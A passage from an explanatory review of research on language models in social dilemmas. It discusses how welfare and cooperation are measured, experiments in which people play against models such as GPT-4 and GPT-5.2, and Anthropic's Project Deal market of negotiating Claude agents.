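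Dvorak and colleagues also combined several games into one welfare index. They paid the model's earnings to a real person, so the joint payoff measures only human welfare.

However, paying the machine's earnings to a real person changes how people play. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2025), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of more than 160 experiments on cooperation between people and machines, and found drastic differences in what happened to the machine's payoff and what participants knew about it. They then compared several arrangements in an online experiment with 1,198 people. One of the games was the dictator game, in which a person decides how much money to give to a partner. According to a summary of the study by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, people were almost twice as willing to share when a real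 person received the machine's earnings as when they had no information about those earnings. People without this information tended to form self-serving beliefs about the machine's payoff.

A study in which nobody receives the model's earnings may therefore find more exploitation of the model than a study with a human beneficiary, even if both use the same model and payoffs. Human earnings are the better main measure when the model plays for nobody, and joint payoff is better when it plays for someone. Either way, readers need to know where the model's earnings went and what participants were told.

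### How the baseline changes comparisons

The same behaviour can produce different welfare figures when the payoffs change. The next table uses the same invented outcome counts and changes only the payoffs.

| Payoffs T, R, P, S (invented counts) | Loss with A | Loss with B | Normalised welfare with A | Normalised welfare with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 17% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 (Tewolde and colleagues) | 15% | 22.5% | 0.70 | 0.55 |
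| 37, 30, 17, 0 (Anwar and Georgalos) | 16% | 24.5% | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 15, 13, 11, 10 | 4% | 6% | 0.75 | 0.625 |

The last row adds 10 points to every payoff in the first. This doesn't change the players' incentives, but it reduces the percentage loss by more than three quarters, because the players now receive most of their points whatever they do. Normalised welfare stays the same, so it is the safer measure for comparing games, although it still depends on the payoffs. With Anwar and Georgalos's payoffs, an exploit event reduces joint welfare by 23 points, almost as much as the 26 lost through mutual defection.

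The public goods game has the same problem with constant amounts. Suppose each player has ten tokens, contributes half of them, and the multiplier is 3. If kept tokens count towards the payoff, each player ends with 20 of a possible 30, or 67%. If researchers count only the gain over the initial ten tokens, each gains 10 of a possible 20, or 50%.

A ratio to the optimum also requires that an optimum exists. In *ToMPO*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) divide the total payoff in the last round by what they call the globally optimal total. In one of their games, models form links with each other and choose how much effort to invest, with no upper limit. Linked players profit from each other's effort. Groups of DeepSeek-R1 players scored about eight billion on this measure. Any ratio above 1 means the denominator was not the highest total payoff available, so this score cannot be read as a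 degree of success.

The bottom of the scale matters just as much. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, define welfare efficiency as the total payoff rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible total in the game and 1 is the highest. They asked three models to write strategies in words and then turn them into programs. Some prompts asked for selfish strategies and others for strategies that favour the group. The programs run without further calls to the models, so they could play 20-round games in groups of up to 256.

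Willis and colleagues then simulated populations of 512 users who copy the model and attitude chosen by more successful users. The next table gives the welfare efficiency these populations reached after about 2,000 generations. The last two columns follow from the rules of each game.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | If all 64 always defected | If all 64 always cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
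| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 0% | 100% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 24% | 75% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 0% | 95% |

Large groups scored 23% in the collective-risk game, which is higher than their score in the public goods game but slightly lower than they would have scored if nobody had ever contributed. In this game, each player who does not contribute keeps one point, and everyone receives two more if at least half the group contributes. The worst total occurs when 31 of the 64 players contribute, because those players give up their points and the group still misses the threshold. That leaves 33 points, compared with 64 if nobody contributes and 160 if exactly 32 do.

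With universal defection as the zero point, the 23% becomes about −2%, and the collective-risk game then scores below the public goods game. Both baselines are valid. Using the lowest possible total as zero keeps every score between 0 and 1, while using universal defection shows whether the group gained anything from its cooperation. Willis and colleagues' main finding, that welfare collapses in large groups, holds with either baseline.

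### When more cooperation lowers welfare

The last column of that table also shows that universal cooperation is not always best. In the collective-risk game, every contribution beyond the threshold is wasted. In the shared-resource game, the total is highest when everyone defects in the final round, because there is no longer any reason to leave some of the resource behind. A cooperation rate therefore cannot replace a welfare measure in these games. For example, Willis and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Mini's group-minded strategies cooperated in 91% of the situations tested in the collective-risk game, although the total is highest when only half the group contributes.

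Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, give a fuller account of how such losses arise. Six copies of a model each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they did not contribute. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all remaining money with probability p. The best average payoff per player is

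opt(p) = max{40(1 − p), 20}.

The first term is what players can expect if nobody contributes, and the second is what they keep if they reach the target exactly. The two are equal at p = 0.5. Below that risk, the group does best to contribute nothing, so normalised welfare with universal defection at 0 would require dividing by zero. Huynh and colleagues instead report the share of opt(p) that a group loses.

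They tested each model in 110 games, ten at each of eleven risk levels from 0 to 1.

| Model | Games reaching the target | Average payoff per player | Payoff lost | Main source of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 | 21% | Contributing at low risk |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 19.2 | 25% | Contributing at low risk |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 18.9 | 26% | Contributing at low risk |
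| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 10.9 | 57% | Missing the target at high risk |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 5.0 | 80% | Contributing beyond the target |

Gemini and Grok both reached the target every time, but Gemini's players kept four times as much as Grok's. Grok's groups usually had enough in the pool by about the seventh round, and each player then contributed another 13 units on average. Qwen's players nearly always contributed 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. At a risk of 90%, they contributed 18.4 units each and missed the target in every game. Each player then had a 10% chance of keeping the remaining 21.6 units, for an expected payoff of about 2.2. Their expected payoff would have been 4 if they had contributed nothing and 20 if they had reached the target.

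Huynh and colleagues use expected payoffs because the actual random draws were unlucky. Their program reused the same ten draws in every condition, and every group that missed the target at a risk of 50% or more suffered the catastrophe. Groups missed the target in 143 games, and 96 of these ended in catastrophe instead of the expected 69. Actual payoffs would have made the choices of the models that missed the target look worse than they were.

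The size of the loss also depends on how averse to risk players should be. At p = 0.1, players who contribute nothing have a 90% chance of keeping 40 units each, worth 36 on average, while players in a group that contributes exactly 120 keep 20 each for certain. The formula counts the certain 20 as a 44% loss, but a strongly risk-averse player could reasonably prefer it. About half of the five models' combined loss comes from contributing towards the target at risks below 50%, so much of that loss depends on the assumption that only average payoffs matter. Risk aversion cannot justify contributing when the risk is zero, but four of the five models still contributed an average of 18 to 37 units per player, and nobody benefited.

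### Payoffs depend on the opponents

Ranking individual models by their payoffs is difficult because a player's earnings depend on whom it meets. Over ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who always defects earns 50 points against someone who always cooperates, but only 14 against a tit-for-tat player. A tit-for-tat player earns 30 against an opponent who always cooperates or another tit-for-tat player. Against a mix of these two opponents, always defecting therefore earns more on average than tit-for-tat only if more than four in nine always cooperate.

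Tewolde and colleagues conclude that a model's performance in games of this kind can be measured only relative to a population of opponents. They told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. The models played the games in their basic form and again with added arrangements, such as repeated play or contracts that let players pay each other for particular moves. The researchers rescaled each model's payoff so that 0 is what it would earn if everyone defected and 1 is what it would earn if everyone cooperated.

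Unlike a group's score, an individual's score on this scale can lie well outside the 0 to 1 range. GPT-4o averaged −0.13 in the basic games because it often cooperated with models that nearly always defected. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, while the average of all six models was 0.80. No outcome in these four games has a higher joint payoff than full cooperation, so a player can only score above 1 at other players' expense. A model's high score therefore doesn't show that it made the group better off.

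Their first measure averages a model's payoff over a population with equal shares of all six models. For another, they simulate a population in which models with higher payoffs gradually replace the others, and calculate each model's payoff against the resulting population. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff in the equal mix and the second-lowest after the population had adapted. Tewolde and colleagues repeated each combination of models only three times and caution against relying on individual combinations, but the example shows how the ranking of the same models can depend on the population they play against.

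Group welfare can also change greatly. With repeated play, the average score rose from 0.59 in the equal mix to 0.99 in the adapted population, because models that sustained cooperation with each other replaced those that did not. In the basic games, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Willis and colleagues found a collapse under a similar imitation process, but with larger groups and no contracts or other arrangements to support cooperation.

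Huynh and colleagues show how individual success can damage the group. Within a single game, whoever contributes less earns more, whether or not the group reaches its target. If it does, the difference in earnings equals the difference in contributions. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but when a copy of Qwen replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, largely because Qwen tended to stop contributing in the last round. When Huynh and colleagues simulated players imitating higher earners within a single group of six, Qwen became the most common model. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, Gemini became the most common at moderate and high risk, because its payoff now also reflected how often its groups succeeded.

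## What have experiments found when people play against a language model?

Only a few experiments have had people play a social dilemma against a language model. Some vary the opponent's label, some vary the personality described in its prompt, and others vary whether people can chat with it, so they test different things.

### One model under three labels

In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the same 30 people played against the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo when it was labelled as a human, a rule-based program and a language model. The participants were aged 18 to 29, and most used language models daily. They showed their choices with cards, and an experimenter relayed these to a colleague in a second room, who entered them into the model. In the "human" session, that colleague posed as the opponent.

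People cooperated in 54.0% of rounds with the "human", 47.7% with the language model and 47.5% with the "program". Jiang and colleagues tested these differences with a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each participant a separate baseline to account for some people cooperating more than others regardless of the label. The human label raised cooperation by 6.3 percentage points over the language-model label (p = 0.029) and by 6.5 over the program label (p = 0.026). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the label had no effect.

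The test results imply a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 12 points for both differences, so the effect could be negligible or quite large. Jiang and colleagues ran twelve tests, covering the effects of label, gender and their combination on four measures. The overall effect of the label on cooperation had a p-value of 0.040, which would not remain significant after a standard correction for just the four measures. The evidence for an effect on decision time is much stronger (p < 0.001). People decided most slowly against the "human", taking about nine seconds a round if the published totals are in seconds, and fastest against the "program".

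The average also combines different patterns for men and women. The 15 men cooperated in 58.4% of rounds with the "human", 51.1% with the language model and 42.4% with the "program". The 15 women cooperated most with the "program", at 52.7%, and least with the language model. Their published rate with the language model, 42.4%, is probably a copying error, because its mean and standard deviation are the same as those for men with the "program". Calculating it from the overall average gives about 44%. The groups are so small that the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

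### Friendly gestures and betrayal

To measure friendliness, Jiang and colleagues looked at the stretches between one round of mutual cooperation and the next, starting from round ten. "Unsolicited cooperation" is the share of those rounds in which the person cooperates, and "trust restoration tolerance" is the share in which the model does. Since the two never both cooperate within a stretch, unsolicited cooperation is essentially the share of rounds in which the model exploits the person, and trust restoration tolerance is the share in which the person exploits the model.

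The label had no significant overall effect on unsolicited cooperation (p = 0.30). Trust restoration tolerance was 43.6% when the opponent was labelled a human and 35.9% when it was labelled a language model (p = 0.008). Jiang and colleagues treat a higher value as a sign that people accept friendly gestures more readily. But a higher value also means the opponent cooperated more often while the person defected, which fits a reluctance to forgive at least as well.

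Both measures also depend on the opponent's moves. In the invented study, 24 rounds with model A and 36 with model B ended without mutual cooperation. If counted from the first round, unsolicited cooperation would be 6 of 24 (25%) with model A and 12 of 36 (33%) with model B. People would appear friendlier towards model B, even though they cooperated with it less often overall and it exploited them twice as often.

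In a questionnaire after the games, 25 of the 30 participants said they condemned betrayal by the language model more than betrayal by the "program". In interviews, participants described the program's defections as the fixed result of code, but some took the language model's defections personally. One was "very angry" that it had defected in the last round. The questionnaire offered only the language model and the program as answers, so it doesn't measure how strongly people condemned the model or whether they would have condemned a human more.

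People played against GPT-4 Turbo under every label, but its moves could still differ because it responded to what each person did. If people defected more against the "program" at first, the model may have defected more in return, which would have lowered their cooperation further. The six-point gap includes both people's first reaction to the label and any later effects of that reaction.

### Promises and the machine penalty

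The machine penalty is a lower rate of cooperation with machines than with people. It can occur even when people don't expect the machine to defect. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2021 experiment by Karpus and colleagues in which people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilt about exploiting it.

*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) is a preprint of a preregistered study that tested whether a model's behaviour could remove the penalty. Between March and May 2024, 1,152 students at five Chinese universities played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Before each round, the two players sent each other two messages.

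A quarter of the students played with each other. The others played with GPT-4, which was prompted to be cooperative, selfish or fair. The cooperative agent was meant to maximise both players' payoffs, and the selfish agent only its own. The fair agent was meant to consider fairness and its partner's payoff but give somewhat more weight to its own interests. Wang and colleagues told half of the students whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines", and told the other half that their partners could be either. This made eight groups of 144 students.

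The payoffs were 80, 70, 40 and 10 points. Defecting against a cooperator earned a player only 10 points more than cooperating and left the partner with 60 fewer. Defecting against a defector earned 30 points more than cooperating, so a player who feared betrayal had a stronger reason to defect than one who hoped to exploit a cooperator.

To count promises, ten people with master's degrees and research experience in game theory read the anonymised messages. Two of them independently judged whether the players had agreed to cooperate, and a third settled any disagreement. A player who then defected had broken a promise:

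promise-breaking rate = (rounds in which the player defects after an agreement) / (rounds with an agreement to cooperate).

The next table shows the results for students who knew whether their partner was a human or a machine. The last column compares people's cooperation rate with the rate in human pairs.

| Partner | Rounds with an agreement | Person breaks it | Agent breaks it | Difference in people's cooperation |
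|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 75.5% | 45.2% | – | – |
| Fair agent | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% | −3.8 points |
| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% | −16.9 points |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% | −26.5 points |

Only the fair agents came close to human partners, with cooperation 3.8 points lower than in human pairs. That difference was not significant, but its 95% interval runs from 13 points lower to 5 points higher, so the result is compatible with either no penalty or a fairly large one.

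### Did people treat fair agents like humans?

People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people. They broke more of their promises to fair agents, but they also reached more agreements with them, which offset the difference. A person agreed to cooperate and then did so in about 38% of rounds with fair agents and 41% with other people. The 41% is based on an agreement rate of 75.5% in human pairs, but the significance tests that Wang and colleagues report suggest the rate was nearer 80%, which would raise the 41% to 44%.

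Fair agents were also much more reliable than human partners, breaking 9.6% of agreements compared with 45.2% for people playing each other. People broke 56.8% of their agreements with fair agents, so they must have exploited the agent in at least 47% of the rounds with an agreement. They might have cooperated more with an equally reliable human partner than they did with the fair agent, so a machine penalty could remain even though the overall cooperation rates are similar. Testing this would require human and machine partners who behave the same way.

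The result for the selfish agents is easier to explain and doesn't require a special dislike of machines. These agents broke 72% of agreements, and people may have defected in response, as they might have with a human who behaved that way.

The cooperative agents are more puzzling, because they never broke an agreement and people still broke 68% of their agreements with them. Wang and colleagues explain the difference through social norms. After the game, they paid participants for correctly estimating how often others in their group had cooperated. People who had played fair agents gave the highest estimates. People who had played cooperative agents were split, with some expecting others to return the agents' generosity and some expecting others to exploit it. These estimates were the strongest predictor of a person's own cooperation. However, participants gave them after playing, so people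 who had cooperated may have assumed that others did too.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that breaking an occasional promise can help an agent by showing that it is ready to stop cooperating with people who do not cooperate in return. In their data, people cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises. But the researchers did not assign agents different rates of promise-breaking. Cooperative agents never broke a promise and fair agents occasionally did, so the rise in cooperation from no broken promises to a few may reflect other differences between the two prompts, including the messages they produced. The agents could also review earlier rounds, so they may have broken promises because people had defected. A direct test would keep the messages the same and vary only how often the agent broke its promises.

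### The comparison across cities

The comparison between fair agents and human partners has another weakness. Among students who knew what kind of partner they had, those paired with fair agents played in Xi'an in March, while the human pairs played in Kunming in May. Women made up 68% of the first group and 48% of the second. Differences between the students could have hidden a machine penalty or made one appear where none existed. Students paired with cooperative or selfish agents also played in Kunming, three weeks before the human pairs, so those comparisons are more reliable.

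In the groups that were not told who their partner was, the games with fair agents and the games between people both took place in Xi'an, on consecutive days. People cooperated 2.2 points less with the fair agents than with other people, and the difference was again not significant. The similar rates are therefore less likely to have resulted from comparing two cities, although people in these groups could generally tell whether their partner was a machine.

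In the same groups, though, the evidence that people cooperate less with cooperative agents than with other people is weaker. The difference was 6.3 points, which was significant in a rank test (p < 0.01) but not in a test that corrects for comparing several groups (p = 0.33). The 4.1-point difference between fair and cooperative agents was not significant in the corrected test either. Support for the claim that only fair agents match human partners therefore comes mainly from the groups that knew whom they were playing.

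### Coordination with and without a prediction prompt

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play repeated games against each other, fixed strategies and people. GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, including the prisoner's dilemma, but poorly in games that require coordination, such as the Battle of the Sexes. The team also changed the model's instructions, without giving it a personality.

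In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. Suppose one option pays 3 points to the first player and 2 to the second, the other pays 2 and 3, and different choices pay nothing. If both players insist on their preferred option, neither earns anything. They can share the gains equally by taking turns, which earns each an average of 2.5 points a round, but this requires each to anticipate the other's next move.

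Akata and colleagues therefore used a prompt they call "social chain-of-thought", which makes GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own. When GPT-4 played with people, this prompt led to better scores and more successful coordination than the ordinary one. Since the model stayed the same, the improvement came from the prompt, which suggests that the earlier failures did not reflect a fixed limit of GPT-4.

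Whether better prediction helps both players depends on the game. In the Battle of the Sexes, both earn more when they coordinate, so a model that anticipates its partner's choice also benefits the partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that correctly predicts cooperation can either cooperate or exploit its partner, and a higher score for the model would not show which it had done.

### Repeated matches with GPT-5.2

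Experiments with newer models are still scarce. Anwar and Georgalos ran one between March and June 2026 with the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. They believe it is the first controlled experiment in which people talk to an AI partner in natural language during repeated games with no known last round. They cite a 2025 study in which chat raised cooperation with language models in single-round games, and a 2026 paper on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a language model as partner.

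Their preregistered study had four groups, and each person belonged to only one.

| Partner and chat | People | Person cooperates | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before each match | 72 | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before each round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| Another person, chat before each round | 54 | 76% | 69% |

Chatting before every round, rather than only once before the match, raised people's cooperation by less than a percentage point. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that there were few breakdowns in cooperation for further conversation to repair, because GPT-5.2 nearly always began by cooperating and rarely defected first.

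When people could chat before every round, they cooperated 8.4 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person (p = 0.051), although the gap was only 3 points in the last three matches. The gap in mutual cooperation was larger, at 14 points (p < 0.001), because GPT-5.2 rarely defected on people who cooperated. People's own cooperation rate is the better measure of whether they treat a machine worse than a person, and it shows no sign that they do when they can chat.

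As in China, the two groups in this comparison played at different sites, the human pairs in Birmingham and the people paired with the model in Lancaster. The human pairs also had 40 seconds to chat, while people playing with the model had 120 to allow time for its replies. No human pairs played without chat, so the experiment cannot show whether a machine penalty exists when people cannot talk to their partner.

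### Who ended cooperation?

Without chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in at least 98% of first rounds, while people did so in 50% to 65%, depending on the match. Cooperation broke down in 64% of matches (about 243). The person defected first in nearly all of these, and GPT-5.2 did so in about one match. With chat, cooperation broke down in 27% to 32% of matches, and people defected first in most of them.

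The low mutual-cooperation rate without chat therefore does not mean that GPT-5.2 set out to exploit people, but its response to defection may have prolonged the loss of cooperation. After a person defected, it punished them for an average of 2.4 rounds, and in about six out of ten cases it kept punishing until the match ended. People facing a defection were more forgiving. A more forgiving model might have restored cooperation sooner, or people might have exploited it more often. The experiment did not vary how the model responded, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities.

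Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies players used by fitting six simple rules to people's moves, allowing for occasional mistakes. Without chat, always defecting fitted about 40% of people, and grim trigger fitted another 40%. With chat before every round, the most common rule was unconditional cooperation against GPT-5.2 and tit-for-tat against another person, each fitting about 40% of people.

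This may mean that people trust a reliable machine more, but the data cannot establish it. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation all produce the same moves until somebody defects. In the group that chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round, only 16% of rounds followed a defection, so a person who appeared to cooperate unconditionally may simply have had no reason to retaliate.

Anwar and Georgalos report that participants kept 94% to 98% of their promises to cooperate if the partner did, but carried out only 50% of their threats to punish. These figures combine messages from people and GPT-5.2. Based on the published percentages, GPT-5.2 wrote about 418 of the 441 conditional promises in chats before a match, and about 545 of the 559 threats in chats before each round. The rates therefore mainly describe GPT-5.2 and are weak evidence about whether people keep their word to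 a language model.

People who chatted with GPT-5.2 before a match cooperated in 84% of rounds. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people broke more than half of their agreements with every type of agent. One likely reason for the difference is that a match with GPT-5.2 usually continued with the same partner, which gave people a reason to keep agreements, while the Chinese students in Wang and colleagues' experiment met a new partner every round. The models, payoffs and participants also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from playing the same partner repeatedly.

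### What the small and large studies could conclude

Jiang and colleagues measured their main effect with 30 people about as precisely as Wang and colleagues did in a much larger experiment. The margin of error for the difference between two labels was about 6 points in the smaller study. In the larger one, the margin for two groups of 144 was about 7 points, before correction for multiple comparisons. The smaller study was this precise because everyone played under all three labels, which removed stable differences between people from the comparison.

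In that design, however, participants meet a "human", a "program" and a language model one after another, so they can see that the researchers are comparing the three and may act on their ideas about how each deserves to be treated. Their experience with one opponent can also affect how they play against the next. Most participants in the larger study knew only one kind of partner, so such comparisons had less influence on them.

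The experiment with thirty people suggests that a label can change cooperation by a few points among young, regular users of language models, but it was too small to establish how men and women differ. Wang and colleagues also had human pairs, so they could compare how people treated GPT-4 with how they treated each other. They showed that people treated the same model very differently under different prompts. Their larger sample did not solve the problem of comparing students from different cities, and neither would ten times as many people at the same sites.

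Unlike the Jaume I experiment with programmed opponents, none of the three studies measured people's expectations before each move, so it is hard to tell how often people defected to exploit a model and how often they defected because they did not trust it. Participants can explain their choices in interviews after the game, but they may reconstruct their reasons from what happened.

None of these experiments with people randomly assigned participants to different language models, which would be necessary to compare models A and B in the invented study. The difference between 84% cooperation with GPT-5.2 and 48% with GPT-4 Turbo can't be attributed to the models alone, because the experiments also differed in payoffs, chat, match length and participants. Wang and colleagues compared four models in simulations with the same personality prompts. The fair agents broke promises least often with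 GPT-4 and most often with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But they played only against other agents, so the simulations don't show how people would have responded to this difference.

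## What changes when the model plays on a person's behalf?

When a model plays as a person's delegate, it makes the moves, and the person keeps the winnings or bears the losses. Its moves also affect the counterpart, the person on the other side. The model can harm the person it represents by playing badly, or the counterpart by playing ruthlessly, and a single welfare figure cannot distinguish these harms.

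In the invented study of twelve people, both models earned 150 points, while the people playing against them earned 150 against model A and 120 against model B. If the models had been playing on other people's behalf, someone choosing between them by their earnings would have had no reason to prefer model A, but anyone playing against them would have had one.

### A market of agents

In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let Claude agents buy and sell personal belongings for 69 volunteers among its San Francisco employees (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). In interviews of less than ten minutes, the volunteers told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. Each person had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards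 as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had earned or spent.

Anthropic ran four separate markets at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most advanced models at the time. In the two mixed markets, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants did not know about this difference, or which market's deals would be carried out. The market chosen was an all-Opus one, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Nobody carried out the deals from the mixed markets, so the results show what participants would have lost by having Haiku, but no participant actually lost money that way.

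| Outcome | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 | Mixed markets |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 | Mixed markets |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 | All four markets |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 | All four markets |

The estimate for the number of deals comes from a regression with person fixed effects, which compares each person only with themselves and so removes the influence of how many items people offered or how desirable those items were. Anthropic clustered the standard errors by person because one person's results are related. The advantage of 2.07 deals is large, since people averaged 5.7 deals per market.

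This estimate depends only on people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, since those who had the same model in both add no information. Judging by Anthropic's figures for the survey that followed, between 28 and 36 people had both models. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but it involves far fewer people than the 782 deals across all four markets might suggest.

Anthropic compared the prices of the same item in different markets, using a regression that estimates the effects of the seller's model and the buyer's model together. An advantage of $2.68 is substantial compared with the median price of $12. As a check, the researchers looked at the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model. Opus sold them for $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011).

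The evidence on prices is weaker than the evidence on deals, because Anthropic assigned the models at random but the agents chose the trades. As Anthropic points out, the regression may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. The standard errors are also clustered only by seller, which doesn't account for similarities between one buyer's purchases, so the estimate of what Opus saves buyers may be less certain than it appears.

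### Is a worse price a loss of welfare?

In one of Anthropic's examples, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer in two markets. The price was $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The lower price would have left the seller $27 worse off and the buyer $27 better off.

Economists call each side's gain from a trade its surplus. If m is the lowest price the seller would accept, v the most the buyer would pay and p the price they agree on, then

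seller's surplus = p − m

buyer's surplus = v − p

joint surplus = (p − m) + (v − p) = v − m.

The price determines how the traders split the joint surplus but doesn't change its size. Suppose the bicycle was worth $30 to the seller and $80 to the buyer. At $65, the seller gains $35 and the buyer gains $15. At $38, the seller gains $8 and the buyer gains $42. The total is $50 at either price, but if the agents fail to agree, the traders lose all of it.

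Anthropic's price results therefore measure a transfer between buyers and sellers. They also suggest that much of the advantage would disappear if everyone had the better model. Replacing Haiku with Opus raises the price by $2.68 on the seller's side and lowers it by $2.45 on the buyer's side, so doing both would raise the price by only 23 cents. People would then need the better model mainly to avoid losing money to others who had it.

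The number of deals is closer to a measure of welfare, because every worthwhile trade that fails is a loss. But in a shared market, one agent's deal can prevent another's, as when an Opus agent buys the only bicycle before a Haiku agent can. The difference of 2.07 deals could mean that Opus found trades that would not otherwise have happened, took trades away from Haiku, or did some of both. Comparing the total surplus of all-Opus and mixed markets could separate these explanations, but with only two markets of each kind, the answer would be very uncertain.

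Some completed deals may also have been mistakes. One agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. The purchase counts as a deal, but it reduced the joint surplus if the second snowboard was worth less to him than to the seller. To measure lost welfare, researchers would need to know what each item was worth to both sides. The interviews included questions about prices, and the answers could provide a rough estimate.

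### Did people notice the weaker agent?

After the four markets closed, participants saw their results from each and ranked them from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 ranked the Haiku result higher. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. The technology news site The Decoder wrote in its headline that the losers "don't even notice".

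The ranking can't support such a firm conclusion. If people were equally likely to prefer either result, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would occur about a third of the time (p = 0.345). But that split is also compatible with anywhere from roughly 40% to 80% of people in general preferring Opus. If the true share were 70%, a study with 28 people would still find no significant difference almost half the time.

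Opus did better on average, but some people may have received a better set of items in their Haiku market, so ranking the Haiku result higher doesn't necessarily mean that someone overlooked a disadvantage. To test whether people notice a disadvantage, researchers would have to compare each person's ranking with how much that person gained in each market.

Participants also rated their satisfaction with individual deals on a seven-point scale. Ratings were 0.22 points higher with Opus than with Haiku (p = 0.378), with a 95% interval from about 0.3 points lower to 0.7 points higher. Average fairness ratings were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. If the two ends stood for buyer and seller, Opus's advantages in selling and buying could cancel out in the average.

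Only 61 of the 69 participants answered the ranking question, and 52 finished the survey. The participants were all volunteers who worked for the company that makes both models, so they may have been unusually pleased with what their agents did. But they could compare four results side by side, which made a weak agent easier to notice than it would be for a customer, who would see only one result. Anthropic's concern about customers is therefore plausible, though the survey is too small to establish it.

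### Can instructions replace a better model?

Some participants asked their agents to be friendly and others told them to bargain hard. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on sales or prices, and concludes that the choice of model mattered much more. If so, people with a weaker agent could do little to make up for it through their instructions.

The estimates are too imprecise to show that instructions have little effect. Items from aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell (p = 0.43, 95% interval from about −8 to 18 points), close to the 6.6 points for Opus. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, but the interval includes savings of over $3, which would be more than the advantage of having Opus.

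People also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed from the others in what they sold or how they priced it. Aggressive sellers received roughly $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Assigning the instructions at random, as Anthropic did with the models, would show more clearly whether they affect the outcome. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which prompting strategies did affect how well agents performed.

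### How people treat someone else's ChatGPT

In Project Deal, agents represented both sides. The delegation experiment introduced earlier instead tested how a person reacts when ChatGPT can take over the other player's decisions. It was published as *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025). Of the 3,552 participants, about 2,900 played, and the other 650 or so only tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from those of people.

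Participants made decisions in five games and received no feedback between them. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 8, 5, 3 and 1, they played four others:

- In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 10 points. If the other rejects it, both get nothing.
- In the trust game, each player has 5 points. The first can send 2, which the experimenters triple to 6, and the second decides how many of the 6 to return.
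- In the stag hunt, two cooperators get 8 points each and two defectors get 4. A lone cooperator gets 1 and the defector 5.
- In the coordination game, both players choose one of five planets. They get 5 points each if they choose the same one and 2 if they don't.

Dvorak and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three arrangements. In the first, ChatGPT made the supported player's decision half the time, and the counterpart made one decision in case they faced a person and another in case they faced ChatGPT. In the second, the supported player chose whether to delegate, and the counterpart again made both decisions. In the third, the counterpart made a single decision without knowing whether the other player had delegated. In half the groups, people could personalise ChatGPT by answering seven questions about themselves, but personalisation did not significantly change how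 counterparts behaved.

The next table combines the two arrangements in which counterparts knew whom they faced. The last column follows from the rules of each game.

| Counterpart's decision | Facing a person | Facing ChatGPT | Effect on joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends points in the trust game | 74% | 62% | Raises it by 4 |
| Points returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 | None |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% | Raises it by 1 or 3 |
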